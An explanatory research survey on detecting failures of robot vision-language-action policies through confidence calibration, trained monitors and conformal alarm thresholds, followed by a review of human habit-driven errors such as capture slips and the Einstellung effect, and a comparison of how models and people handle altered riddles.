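In six combinations, Zollo and Zemel also tracked confidence during the attempt. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest around the middle. By then the policy has processed more of the scene, whereas near the end it can have high confidence in its next movement even when the attempt can no longer succeed. Averaging confidence from the start of the attempt separated failures from successes better, but still gave high confidence to groups of attempts that nearly all failed.

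During an attempt, a robot can't determine exactly when it is halfway, because that depends on how long the attempt will last. It would have to estimate its progress.

Two corrections improved calibration. For the first, a language model rephrased each instruction in 20 ways, and Zollo and Zemel averaged the policy's confidence over these versions while the robot followed the original wording. This lowered the ECE in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The second was Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the outcomes of past attempts and replaces a confidence $c$ with

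$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) differed by up to a factor of two between action dimensions, so Zollo and Zemel corrected the confidence for each dimension separately, using two fitted numbers per dimension, before averaging. This consistently gave a lower ECE than a single correction to the overall confidence, in some cases by almost 20%.

These results provide little evidence about altered scenes, because developers had fine-tuned each policy on the suite where Zollo and Zemel tested it. Neither correction is designed to detect an alteration. A policy that reaches for the usual object regardless of the instruction could stay confident under all 20 phrasings. Platt scaling, like temperature scaling, can't react to a change that leaves the token probabilities the same.

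### Training the confidence on outcomes

Token probabilities can be poor at separating failures from successes. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a monitor of the same name, tested four summaries of token probabilities on LIBERO's long tasks. Their AUROC for detecting failures was between 0.44 and 0.54 for OpenVLA and between 0.47 and 0.69 for π0-FAST, a token-based version of π0.

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tried to improve the ranking by training OpenVLA's own probabilities on outcomes. The method pairs an observation $o^+$ from a successful attempt with an observation $o^-$ from a failed attempt at the same task, each after a similar fraction of the attempt's duration. It then minimises

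$$\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; 0.2 - c(o^+) + c(o^-)\bigr)\bigr]^2$$

where $c$ is the average top probability. With confidences of 0.85 for the success and 0.80 for the failure, the loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. It reaches zero once the success leads by 0.2.

On 100 held-out starting configurations of LIBERO's long tasks, the AUROC for ranking failures rose after training from 0.4485, using the least confident of the seven dimensions, to 0.7392, using their average. The least confident dimension alone gave 0.7327 after training, so the choice of summary explains little of the gain.

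Godwin also trained a linear probe to predict failure from the unchanged policy's features, and it scored 0.6436. The retrained policy scored higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, which includes zero, so the result doesn't settle which predicts failure better. On the 50 configurations used to choose settings, the probe scored higher, at 0.703 compared with 0.630 for the retrained policy.

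Retraining also changes the probabilities that select the robot's movements. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs (58%, 54% and 53%). That drop is small for a test with 100 configurations, but a probe avoids the risk because it does not change the policy. Godwin did not test alarms or altered scenes.

### Monitors outside the policy

Other methods also leave the policy unchanged and compute a failure score from its features or its planned movements. SAFE works in four steps:

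1. Run the policy on several tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Record the features from the policy's last layer throughout each attempt.
3. Train a small network to give high scores to the features from failed attempts and low scores to those from successful ones.
4. During a new attempt, raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that depends on the time elapsed.

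The method relies on failures in different tasks having similar features. In one example, the features moved into a region shared by other failures when the robot dropped a pot. The method doesn't require anyone to mark when an attempt went wrong.

FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), needs no data from failed attempts, which can be hard to collect in enough variety. It learns a score for how far the robot departs from successful behaviour and, again, compares it with a threshold that varies over time. Its best-performing score, logpZO, uses a neural network to model the distribution of successful attempts. However, *SAFE* argues that a general-purpose robot will often meet unfamiliar situations it can handle, so a monitor shouldn't treat all of them as failures.

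*VLAConf* also scores resemblance to successful demonstrations, by estimating how often similar states occurred in them. It assigns each moment of a demonstration a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict that list from the policy's features. If a state occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly. If it occurs $n$ times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, whose entries have an expected square of $1/n$. Predictions far from zero therefore indicate rare states. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after lifting. Platt scaling then converts the score into a confidence.

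Consistency checks look at the movements instead. One kind samples several movements for the same situation and measures how much they differ. Another relies on replanning, since many policies plan a sequence of movements, execute the first part and then plan again. This check, called STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, and a large mismatch suggests that the policy may be failing.

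Checking whether a policy's samples are consistent takes extra time. In the *SAFE* experiments, generating ten samples instead of one took π0 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long, whereas SAFE's own network added less than a millisecond. A consistency check would probably also miss the failure if the policy reached for the same empty spot every time.

### Setting the threshold

SAFE and FAIL-Detect set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past successes to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose that 19 successful attempts are available, and that we record the highest failure score in each. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the score with rank

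$$\lceil (19+1)(1-0.1) \rceil = 18$$

when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose that this score is 0.47. If a new successful attempt is like the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 18th of the original scores only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens at most 10% of the time.

The threshold can also change during an attempt, following the average score of successful attempts at each stage. The procedure is then applied to each attempt's largest excess over that average. For example, if the average is 0.1 at the start and 0.3 during the grasp, and the permitted excess is 0.12, the threshold is 0.22 at the start and 0.42 during the grasp.

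The argument requires exchangeability, meaning the joint probability of the 20 scores doesn't depend on their order. An altered scene can violate this. Suppose six of the 19 scores exceed 0.37, and clutter on the table adds 0.1 to every score without making the robot fail. Then about 32% of successful attempts (6 in 19) would set off an alarm instead of 10%.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only successful attempts. It doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch a given share of failures or that an alarm is likely to be right. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, as with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If the robot smoothly delivers the wrong item and the attempt's features resemble those of a success, the score may stay below the threshold without violating the guarantee.

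### Familiar and held-out tasks

*SAFE* compared many of these scores in simulation, both on tasks the monitor was trained on and on held-out tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting failures. Most rows cover four combinations of policy and benchmark, but STAC covers three and token probabilities cover two, because they don't apply to every policy.

| Score | Tasks in the monitor's training | Held-out tasks |
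|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, best summary | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| STAC, ten samples | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The consistency checks did no worse on held-out tasks, as expected, because they don't learn from the training tasks. The Mahalanobis distance's performance fell the most in one benchmark, SimplerEnv, from 0.88 to 0.53. The version of logpZO in this test also learned from failed attempts, so its result isn't a direct test of FAIL-Detect.

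The held-out tasks were new to the monitor but not necessarily to the policy, because the released LIBERO policies had already been tuned on that benchmark. This part of the comparison therefore tests whether a monitor can transfer from one familiar task to another, which is easier than detecting that a familiar input has changed.

*VLAConf* reports an AUROC of 0.876 for π0.5 on three ordinary LIBERO suites. Always predicting the average success rate gives a lower ECE (0.017 against 0.062) but an AUROC of only 0.5.

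The 0.876 may be too high because *VLAConf* measured the score halfway through each attempt, and counted successful attempts only up to the first success. If a success took 120 steps and a failure ran to a limit of 300, the score would be measured at steps 60 and 150. The step number is one of the monitor's inputs, so it could reveal the outcome.

Results on a real robot were weaker. In 151 attempts at three tasks, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Predicting each task's success rate for every attempt would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those success rates come from the test outcomes, but the comparison shows that VLAConf's probabilities added little or nothing to knowing how hard each task was.

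### Altered scenes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, adapted SAFE to altered scenes by using contrast sets, which are slightly changed versions of the original situations. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects to the table or rephrased the instruction, then reran the unchanged policy and labelled the outcomes. They used the new attempts both to train the monitor and to set its threshold.

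They tested the monitor on LIBERO-Plus and on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of failures the monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. Each score is an average over thresholds set for values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Policy and setting | Alarm every time | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
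| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row. With π0 on the real robot, however, both did worse than raising an alarm on every attempt. At $\alpha = 0.1$, SAFE's F1 score was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30. Given how common failures were, those scores imply that SAFE caught only about one failure in ten and SAFECAST only about one in five.

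Rajaprakash and colleagues also compute areas under a curve from the thresholds in the sweep, so the values aren't comparable with the AUROCs above. They acknowledge that contrast sets don't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Adding more kinds of change, such as coloured tabletops and passive-voice instructions, generally made the monitor worse than using only extra objects and paraphrases.

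Most of these contrast sets leave the right action unchanged, but one reversed the goal by telling the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate. π0's success rate fell from above 90% to around 50%, so it often carried out the familiar task it had been told to avoid. Training the monitor on such attempts didn't improve its F1 score on LIBERO-Plus. But the changes in LIBERO-Plus mostly preserve the goal, so the score doesn't show whether the monitor learned to detect a reversed goal.

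*VLAConf* also tested its confidence estimates on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, after Platt scaling on labelled attempts from each altered suite. Before the robot first moved, the estimates gave almost no information about which attempts would succeed. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, their average Brier score was 0.173, the same as from assigning every attempt the success rate for its type of change. The score fell to 0.033 during execution, though the timing of the checks may again have helped.

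The recalibration matters most when the LIBERO-PRO instruction is for a different task, because OpenVLA-OFT then succeeds only 2.4% of the time. The calibrator learns to predict failure from labelled attempts at those tasks. These labels aren't available when a robot first receives such an instruction, and the results don't show what confidence the monitor would have reported without them.

### How early the warning comes

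An alarm is most useful if it comes before the robot breaks or spills something. *SAFE* measures warning time as the fraction of a failed attempt that has passed when the score first crosses the threshold, and counts a missed failure as 1. It also compares this time with when people judged that the attempt had failed or needed intervention. In simulation, SAFE could detect many failures early, potentially before people did. But in the examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

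In *CalVLA*, the ranking was more accurate later in an attempt, with an AUROC of 0.70 after 130 steps and 0.78 after 260. Godwin warns against attributing the increase simply to waiting, because the later figure leaves out attempts that had already finished.

For altered scenes, the evidence on timing is thinner. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured whether alarms were right but not how early they came.

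### What a robot can do after an alarm

When its confidence is low, a robot can stop, go back to an earlier position or hand control to a person. Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping only if the gripper is also near or touching an object, since the robot can otherwise continue safely and gather more information. In their example, a robot tries to put a wine bottle on a rack. In one attempt, its confidence dropped sharply before contact and it later knocked the bottle over, which stopping could have prevented. In another, its confidence fell below the threshold during the grasp, but the attempt succeeded.

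*VLAConf* tested temporary help from an expert policy in 300 simulated attempts with π0.5. When an alarm went off, the expert took over for up to four short sequences of movements, and then π0.5 continued. Without help, 88.7% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 94.7% when the expert helped in the 10% of attempts with the highest risk scores, and 89.7% when it helped in a random 9%.

Attempts were selected for help using risk scores from complete recordings, which a robot wouldn't have while still working. Helping in more attempts barely changed the success rate, which was 92.0% with help in 30% of attempts and 92.3% with help in all of them, perhaps because a handoff can leave the arm in a position that π0.5 handles badly. These differences are small enough to be partly chance. The expert succeeded 97.7% of the time when it performed the whole task.

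A robot could also ask a question before it moves. Zollo and Zemel describe KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot's language-model planner should ask for help with an ambiguous instruction. This would help if someone asked for "the sauce" with two kinds on the table, but not if the policy received a clear request for tomato sauce and confidently reached for the alphabet soup.

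## When do skilled people let habit take over in a changed situation?

Skilled people are most likely to let habit take over when a new action starts like a well-practised one and their attention is elsewhere at the point where the two diverge. Time pressure makes this error more likely. People usually notice it soon afterwards if they know what they meant to do, but they often miss errors that come from misreading the situation. Much of the evidence from everyday life is self-reported. Researchers can measure errors more precisely in the laboratory, but in many studies they have had trouble producing habits at all.

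### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by comparing what people do with what they intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the action departs from it, as when a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a lapse, the person forgets, as when a nurse does not remember a dose until it is late. In a mistake, the person acts as intended but the plan is wrong for the goal, as when a doctor carefully adjusts an antibiotic dose using the wrong formula.

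Familiarity can lead to mistakes as well as slips. In another of Reason's examples, a doctor sees a child with a fever during a flu epidemic and fails to recognise meningitis. Diagnosing flu is a good rule for most feverish children at that time, but the doctor has missed the sign that it doesn't apply to this one. The doctor acted as intended, so comparing the action with the intention would not reveal the error.

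Familiarity can also affect what people see. Train drivers who are used to a green signal at a particular place occasionally perceive a red one there as green, and respond as they should to a green one. Reason explains that people doing a well-practised task sometimes accept a rough match to what they expect.

### Capture errors and the diaries

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, describes driving home from his university when he had meant to go to the fish store. The two routes are almost identical, so if he forgets to leave the usual one at a particular place, he ends up at home. He calls this a capture error, in which a frequent or well-learned sequence of actions takes over from a similar one that the person intended. Norman also quotes William James's 1890 description of absent-minded people who went to their bedrooms to dress for dinner but undressed and got into bed.

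What Reason calls "strong habit intrusions", also known as "strong but wrong" errors, are orderly and complete actions that belong to a different activity. That activity is usually one the person has done often and recently, and it tends to involve similar places, movements and objects. Reason estimates that these errors make up about 40% of absent-minded slips.

These slips are more likely when a new goal requires people to depart from routine, or when changed conditions require them to do a familiar action differently. They can also occur when someone enters a familiar room without a clear purpose, or when a new place resembles a familiar one. One person Reason quotes took out his wallet at a library turnstile, although he knew he didn't have to pay. In most cases, a distraction or worry has drawn the person's attention away at a critical point. But too much attention can also cause errors.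 People who check their progress on a routine task after an interruption may misjudge it and repeat or omit a step.

The evidence for these patterns comes largely from collections of everyday errors. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He preferred records that the person or an observer had made immediately and that included what the person had been thinking and how they discovered the slip. Some of his other sources, such as older reports of pilots' errors, did not meet that standard.

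Such records show what forms slips take, but they are a poor guide to how often slips happen. People can't report errors they never noticed, and they are probably more likely to write down an amusing error than a dull one. The collections also leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Suppose someone sets out for home 250 times in a year and for the fish store 10 times, and misses the turn for the store twice. The diary would contain two slips, which is less than 1% of all the drives but 20% of those on which the plan had changed. The people who report slips may also judge how familiar the intruding activity was, and having just slipped into it could affect their judgement.

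### A bus and an infusion pump

Accident investigations provide some outside evidence. In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a route that he normally drove in a single-decker. The road looked the same as usual, but this time he was driving a double-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off its top deck, killing six people. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason counts the crash as a strong habit intrusion, though the driver's statement would also fit a memory lapse.

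Another case shows how hard it can be to establish that habit caused an error. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a hospital patient who was supposed to receive a drug at 6.8 millilitres per hour. The infusion pump ran at 68, and the patient died the next day. Investigators found that the decimal-point key needed more force than the digit keys, so a nurse could easily think they had pressed it when the pump, which gave no feedback, had not registered it.

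This account doesn't show that the nurse followed a habit. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that many medical devices log the number the device accepted rather than the keys someone pressed, so the log is often not enough to determine who or what caused an error. But they argue that skill makes such errors harder to catch, because people pay less attention to the display as they learn what it normally shows.

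Habits from one device can also be wrong for another that looks similar. The manual of the Graseby 3400, a widely used pump, compares its number entry to a calculator's. If someone accidentally enters 1.2.3, a calculator will generally read it as 1.23, but the pump reads it as 1.3 and gives no warning. Thimbleby and Cairns propose a keypad that rejects invalid numbers, and calculate that it could roughly halve the probability of entering a number that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. The keypad would still have accepted 68, which is a valid number.

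### Competing schemas

Norman explains capture errors using schemas, which are organised units of memory that control actions. An intention, such as driving home, activates a parent schema, which activates child schemas for steps such as braking and turning. Each schema has an activation level and a set of conditions that trigger it. A skilled person needs to specify only the general intention, and the steps then largely run by themselves.

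Norman assumes that the more active a schema is, the less closely a situation has to match the conditions that trigger it. A habit can therefore start in a situation that only roughly fits it, while a new, weakly active plan can fail to start even in the situation it was made for.

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) propose that active schemas compete for control, and that a schema takes control when its activation exceeds its threshold. They call this contention scheduling. A supervisory attentional system can influence the competition by raising or lowering activation. People need this system for new, poorly learned or dangerous actions, for planning, and for overriding habits; otherwise, schemas compete without it.

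A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a short distraction can matter so much. Suppose that at the junction the schema for turning towards home has an activation of 0.8, the schema for turning towards the fish store has 0.5, and the driver follows the more active one. Thinking about the fish adds 0.4 to the store schema, raising it to 0.9, so the driver turns towards the store. If a passenger's question reduces that addition to 0.1, the store schema reaches only 0.6 and the driver turns towards home. The driver may think of the fish again a minute later, but will already have passed the junction.

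Norman's theory fits many reported slips, partly because he designed it to explain them. He acknowledges that any classification of slips depends on a theory and that most slips have several causes. The fish-store error could count as capture by the route home or as a loss of activation in the plan to turn off, and a diary entry can't show which.

In 2004, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut proposed an account without separate schemas. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to make simulated coffee and tea. The network's only record of its task was its internal numbers. When they added random noise to those numbers, the network sometimes continued with the wrong routine after reaching a situation that was similar in both, for example by adding cream to tea after a step that both drinks share. On this account, a capture error happens because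 the person's internal record of what they are doing has drifted towards a similar activity, and stored plans don't compete. Both accounts predict errors where routines overlap, so we can't use the existence of such errors to choose between them.

Other experiments show that people can know a new rule and still fail to follow it. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which participants read out letters from one side of a display. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign showed them which side to read from next. Some participants ignored the sign, although they could state the rule before and after the task.

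Roca and colleagues tested whether a reminder of an old rule makes people worse at following a new one. They read short lists aloud to 101 healthy adults, who repeated them according to a rule that changed from task to task. For example, participants repeated digits in the original order in one task, then had to reverse them in the next. Some lists, such as 2-8-8-2, had the same answer under both rules. Participants made more errors on the list right after one of these than on ordinary lists, as one would expect if the shared answer had reactivated the old rule.

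The evidence for capture is weaker than this suggests. The increase over ordinary lists was clear in only one of the three tasks Roca and colleagues analysed, and the wrong answers didn't necessarily follow the old rule. They conclude that reactivating a rule may interfere with performance more generally. They also found four clearer cases among 52 people in another project. These four had named words beginning with "p" and were then asked to name animals. After coming up with an animal beginning with "p", they gave "p" words that weren't animals. One of the four was a healthy volunteer.

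### When the familiar solution still works

Habit can also affect how people solve problems, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. In 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people problems about measuring water with three jars. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar and pour off the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

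$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

After several problems with the same solution, participants received jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without that practice usually found the short one. Another problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised method gives 42, so only the short method, 28 − 3, works, and many of the practised participants failed to find it.

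Using the long method for a target of 20 is inefficient but not wrong, so only the problem with a target of 25 shows an error caused by habit. That error would be a mistake rather than a slip, since the participants do what they intend.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found a similar effect in expert chess players in 2008. They used a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the well-known win said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at squares that mattered for the familiar one. When a small change to the position ruled out the familiar win, strong players could find the shorter one, so a lack of skill did not explain why they had missed it before.

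### Practice and time pressure

If habits cause slips, more practice should lead to more slips when something changes. *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 31 people on two consecutive days. A red dot appeared in one of four squares, and participants pressed the matching key. Nobody told them that the dot followed a repeating 12-step sequence. In training, they went through the unaltered sequence 198 times each day. In two test blocks, every second run through the sequence left out one step, which gave participants 33 chances per block to slip by pressing the key for the missing step.

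These slips increased by an average of 6.9 between the two test blocks on the first day and 4.2 on the second. By the study's criterion, 29 of the 31 participants showed a reliable increase over the whole experiment. Participants made fewer errors on the unaltered sequence on the second day than on the first, so practice made them better at the familiar sequence but worse at handling a change to it.

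Participants' median response time in the test blocks also fell with practice, from 343 to 251 milliseconds, and those who responded faster made more slips. The task encouraged speed by shortening the time limit after every three consecutive correct responses. Participants may have had a stronger habit by the end, or they may have started pressing before they had fully processed the dot. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because practice and speed increased together.

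*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025) describes and extends a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues. In that experiment, people practised pressing a particular key for each stimulus, and then the researchers changed some of the pairings and controlled how long participants had to prepare each response. People with extensive practice gave more of the old responses when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. This suggests that the old response becomes ready first and that people can replace it if they have time.

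Oh and Collins wanted to produce such slips without forcing people to respond at a set moment. Participants learned which keys moved an orange character through a maze. In one experiment, 44 people practised for 200 trials and 48 people for 600. The character then turned blue, and the correct keys for two of the maze's four arms swapped places. The final test mixed orange and blue trials. Participants saw the colour only at the start of each trial, so they had to remember it. At the last step, they could press several keys within three seconds.

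In this test, a slip is a press that would have been right for the other colour. The researchers combined the error rates for the swapped arms into a habit index:

$$\text{HI} = \Bigl(P^{\text{blue}}_{\text{slip}} - \tfrac{1}{2}P^{\text{blue}}_{\text{random}}\Bigr) - \Bigl(P^{\text{orange}}_{\text{slip}} - \tfrac{1}{2}P^{\text{orange}}_{\text{random}}\Bigr)$$

Subtracting half the rate of other errors corrects for slips that happen by chance. If someone makes 20% slips and 8% other errors on blue trials, and 6% slips and 4% other errors on orange trials, the index is (20 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 12 percentage points.

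The group with more practice had a higher index between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, but the difference had largely disappeared after two seconds. The groups were about equally accurate overall. The extra practice seems to have affected people's first impulses more than their ability to give the right answer in the end. The index can rise because habit does more harm or because extra practice reduces slips on the familiar orange trials, and Oh and Collins found changes in both directions.

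### Do laboratory tests measure everyday habits?

Oh and Collins designed their task partly because many earlier tasks had failed to show the main sign of a habit, which is that behaviour becomes less flexible with more training. They suggest that participants in experiments concentrate hard enough to override their habits. The effect in their own task was reliable only when the task included features meant to reduce that concentration, such as several steps per trial and frequent switches between colours. People's performance on the older tasks also tends to vary with their capacity for deliberate control rather than with the everyday habits they report.

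Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, compared a standard laboratory task with a habit that people formed at home. Participants put a coloured cover on their front-door key and a different one on a dummy key beside it. After three or six weeks, they swapped the covers. Over the next four days, they recorded after coming home whether they had reached for the wrong key, how long the choice had seemed to take, how much effort it took, and whether they had been thinking about the keys.

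After the swap, people made more mistakes and needed more effort and time, though the increase in mistakes only just reached statistical significance. The swap was about as disruptive after three weeks of practice as after six. Choosing the key after the swap also took more effort than it had when the covers were new, as one would expect if people had to overcome a habit as well as learn a new colour.

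In the laboratory task, participants learned to open boxes marked with pictures of fruit by pressing a left or right button. The researchers then announced that some of the rewards inside had lost their value, and participants had to stop opening the boxes that held them. Participants still responded to 31% of these boxes, compared with 81% of the boxes whose rewards kept their value. Researchers treat such a failure to hold back as a sign of habit.

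Among the 38 people with complete data, performance on this task didn't significantly correlate with the increase in time, effort and mistakes at the front door. The published correlation of 0.12 and p-value of 0.92 can't both be right for this sample size, but neither would indicate a relationship. The study was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. However, people who did worse on the task had larger increases in attention to their keys after the swap (a correlation of −0.39).

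Linnebank and colleagues suggest that the laboratory task mainly measures deliberate control, because people had too little training to form strong habits. They saw each picture only 12 times, far less practice than in the experiment by Grundmann and colleagues. People with weaker deliberate control might then have to pay more attention to their keys after a change. Linnebank and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. But the finding is a reason not to use a score on such a task to measure how often someone will act out of habit at home.

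### Noticing one's own errors

Healthy people usually detect at least 90% of their errors in simple laboratory tasks where they have to respond quickly to a central symbol and ignore the symbols beside it (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013, *Error awareness and the insula*). They know the correct response, so they can compare it with what they did. Norman mentions that people sometimes notice a slip just before it happens but too late to stop it, and he concludes that a separate process must monitor actions as they happen.

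People notice a smaller share of their errors when they lack the information that would have told them the right answer. They also miss more errors when a symbol is hard to see, when they have to remember several competing rules, or when a task is monotonous. Errors of interpretation are especially hard to notice because people often make them with high confidence. A doctor who treats meningitis as flu, for example, has no correct diagnosis in mind to compare with the wrong one.

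*Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2013) describes two electrical brain signals, measured at the scalp, that accompany an error. The error negativity begins at about the time of the wrong response and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. The error positivity peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is more closely linked to people's awareness of it. Klein and colleagues add that the anterior insula, a brain region, is more active when people notice an error than when they don't. They suggest that awareness develops as evidence builds up from several sources, such as an unexpected movement, a change in heart rate or a bad outcome.

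For years, many researchers believed that the brain registers errors even when people don't notice them. Eleven studies had found an error negativity of similar size for noticed and unnoticed errors, but six others had found a larger one for noticed errors. Shalgi and Deouell thought that people had suspected some of the "unnoticed" errors but hadn't reported them. After each response, they asked participants whether it was correct and had them bet money on that judgement.

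When participants made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the error negativity was no larger than after a correct response. When they were unsure, it was intermediate after both errors and correct responses. Shalgi and Deouell conclude that the error negativity is not evidence of error detection without awareness. The bets also show that people can be highly confident in a wrong response, even in a simple task.

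### After an error

People tend to respond more slowly after an error. Their accuracy often stays the same or falls, although psychologists long took the slowing as a sign of greater caution. In *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) tested why by controlling how long people had to prepare. Participants always responded about two seconds after a trial began, but the symbol showing which of four keys to press could appear at any time before then.

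The researchers modelled the probability of a correct response after a preparation time $t$ as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid t) = \alpha\,\bigl[1 - F(t)\bigr] + \beta\, F(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability that the response is ready by then, $\alpha$ is the chance of guessing correctly before it is ready, and $\beta$ is the chance of giving the right response once it is. In the first experiment, preparation took 523 milliseconds on average and $\beta$ was 0.97. If a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, accuracy after 523 milliseconds should be halfway between 0.25 and 0.97, or 0.61. With plenty of time it should approach 0.97, and the remaining 3% of responses are slips.

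After an error, people took no longer to prepare a response, but they were less likely to give the right one even when they had enough time. This probability, $\beta$, fell by only one or two percentage points in the first two experiments, which had a one-second pause between trials. Without a pause, it fell from 0.96 to 0.91, so slips rose from about 4% to 9%. Accuracy was still lower after an error when the pause lasted two seconds. The extra slips tended to repeat the previous mistake.

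Adkins and colleagues therefore suggest that slowing down after an error may help people compensate for a temporary drop in performance. Researchers can't assign errors at random, though, so spells of inattention could also explain why errors occur close together. The participants had only just learned which key went with which symbol, so the experiments don't show whether a driver who misses one turn out of habit is more likely to miss the next.

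## How far does the comparison between models and people hold?

Models and people can both go wrong by giving too much weight to a familiar reading of a situation and too little to a detail that has changed. The comparison works fairly well for mistakes, such as diagnosing flu during an epidemic when the patient has a different illness. It works less well for slips, because a person who slips still intends to do one thing but does another. The studies that gave the same altered problems to models and people tested people with little or no practice on the originals, so they can't show whether habit would have misled practiced people too.

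### When the familiar answer is a reasonable bet

Suppose that the familiar version of a problem is 99 times as common as the altered one, and that a reader notices a detail that is 10 times as likely to appear in the altered version. The odds in favour of the familiar version are then

$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{10} = 9.9$$

which is a probability of 9.9/10.9, or 91%. For example, take 9,900 familiar problems and 100 altered ones. The detail appears in 80 of the altered problems and, because of typing errors, in 792 of the familiar ones. Someone who gives the familiar answer to all 872 is right 91% of the time, but wrong on every altered problem.

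An error on an altered problem can result from following a good rule. Whether the rule is good depends on how common the familiar version is where the system is used and how strong the evidence is. The table gives the probability that the familiar reading is right.

| Changed detail | 99 in 100 problems are familiar | Half are familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence, 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| Strong evidence, 1,000 to 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
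| Ignored | 99% | 50% |

When the evidence is weak and altered problems are rare, a careful reader and one who ignores the detail give the same answer, but the careful reader is 91% confident and the other is 99% confident. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the careful reader's expected loss from answering is 1.8 times the loss from asking, so they should ask. The other reader estimates it at only 0.2 times the loss from asking and sees no reason to ask.

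It is hard to argue that the robots made a reasonable guess when they delivered the original item. People rarely write "tomato sauce" when they mean "alphabet soup", so the instruction was strong evidence of what the person wanted. The case is less clear for a language model given a famous puzzle with one word changed, because people do mistype and misremember puzzles.

### Riddles without a trick

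*The Riddle Riddle*, published in June 2026, tested models and people on altered riddles. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

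Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. At Princeton University, 100 adults each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The researchers also tested the models' memory by giving them the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. All figures in the table are percentages.

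| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |

The models and the people were about equally accurate across both kinds of question, at 68% and 66%, but they made opposite kinds of errors. The models answered altered riddles as if they contained a trick 49.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for people, and 90.8% of the models' errors on these riddles involved an unnecessary trick. People more often missed a trick that was there, and 57.6% of their errors on the original riddles came from reading the question literally.

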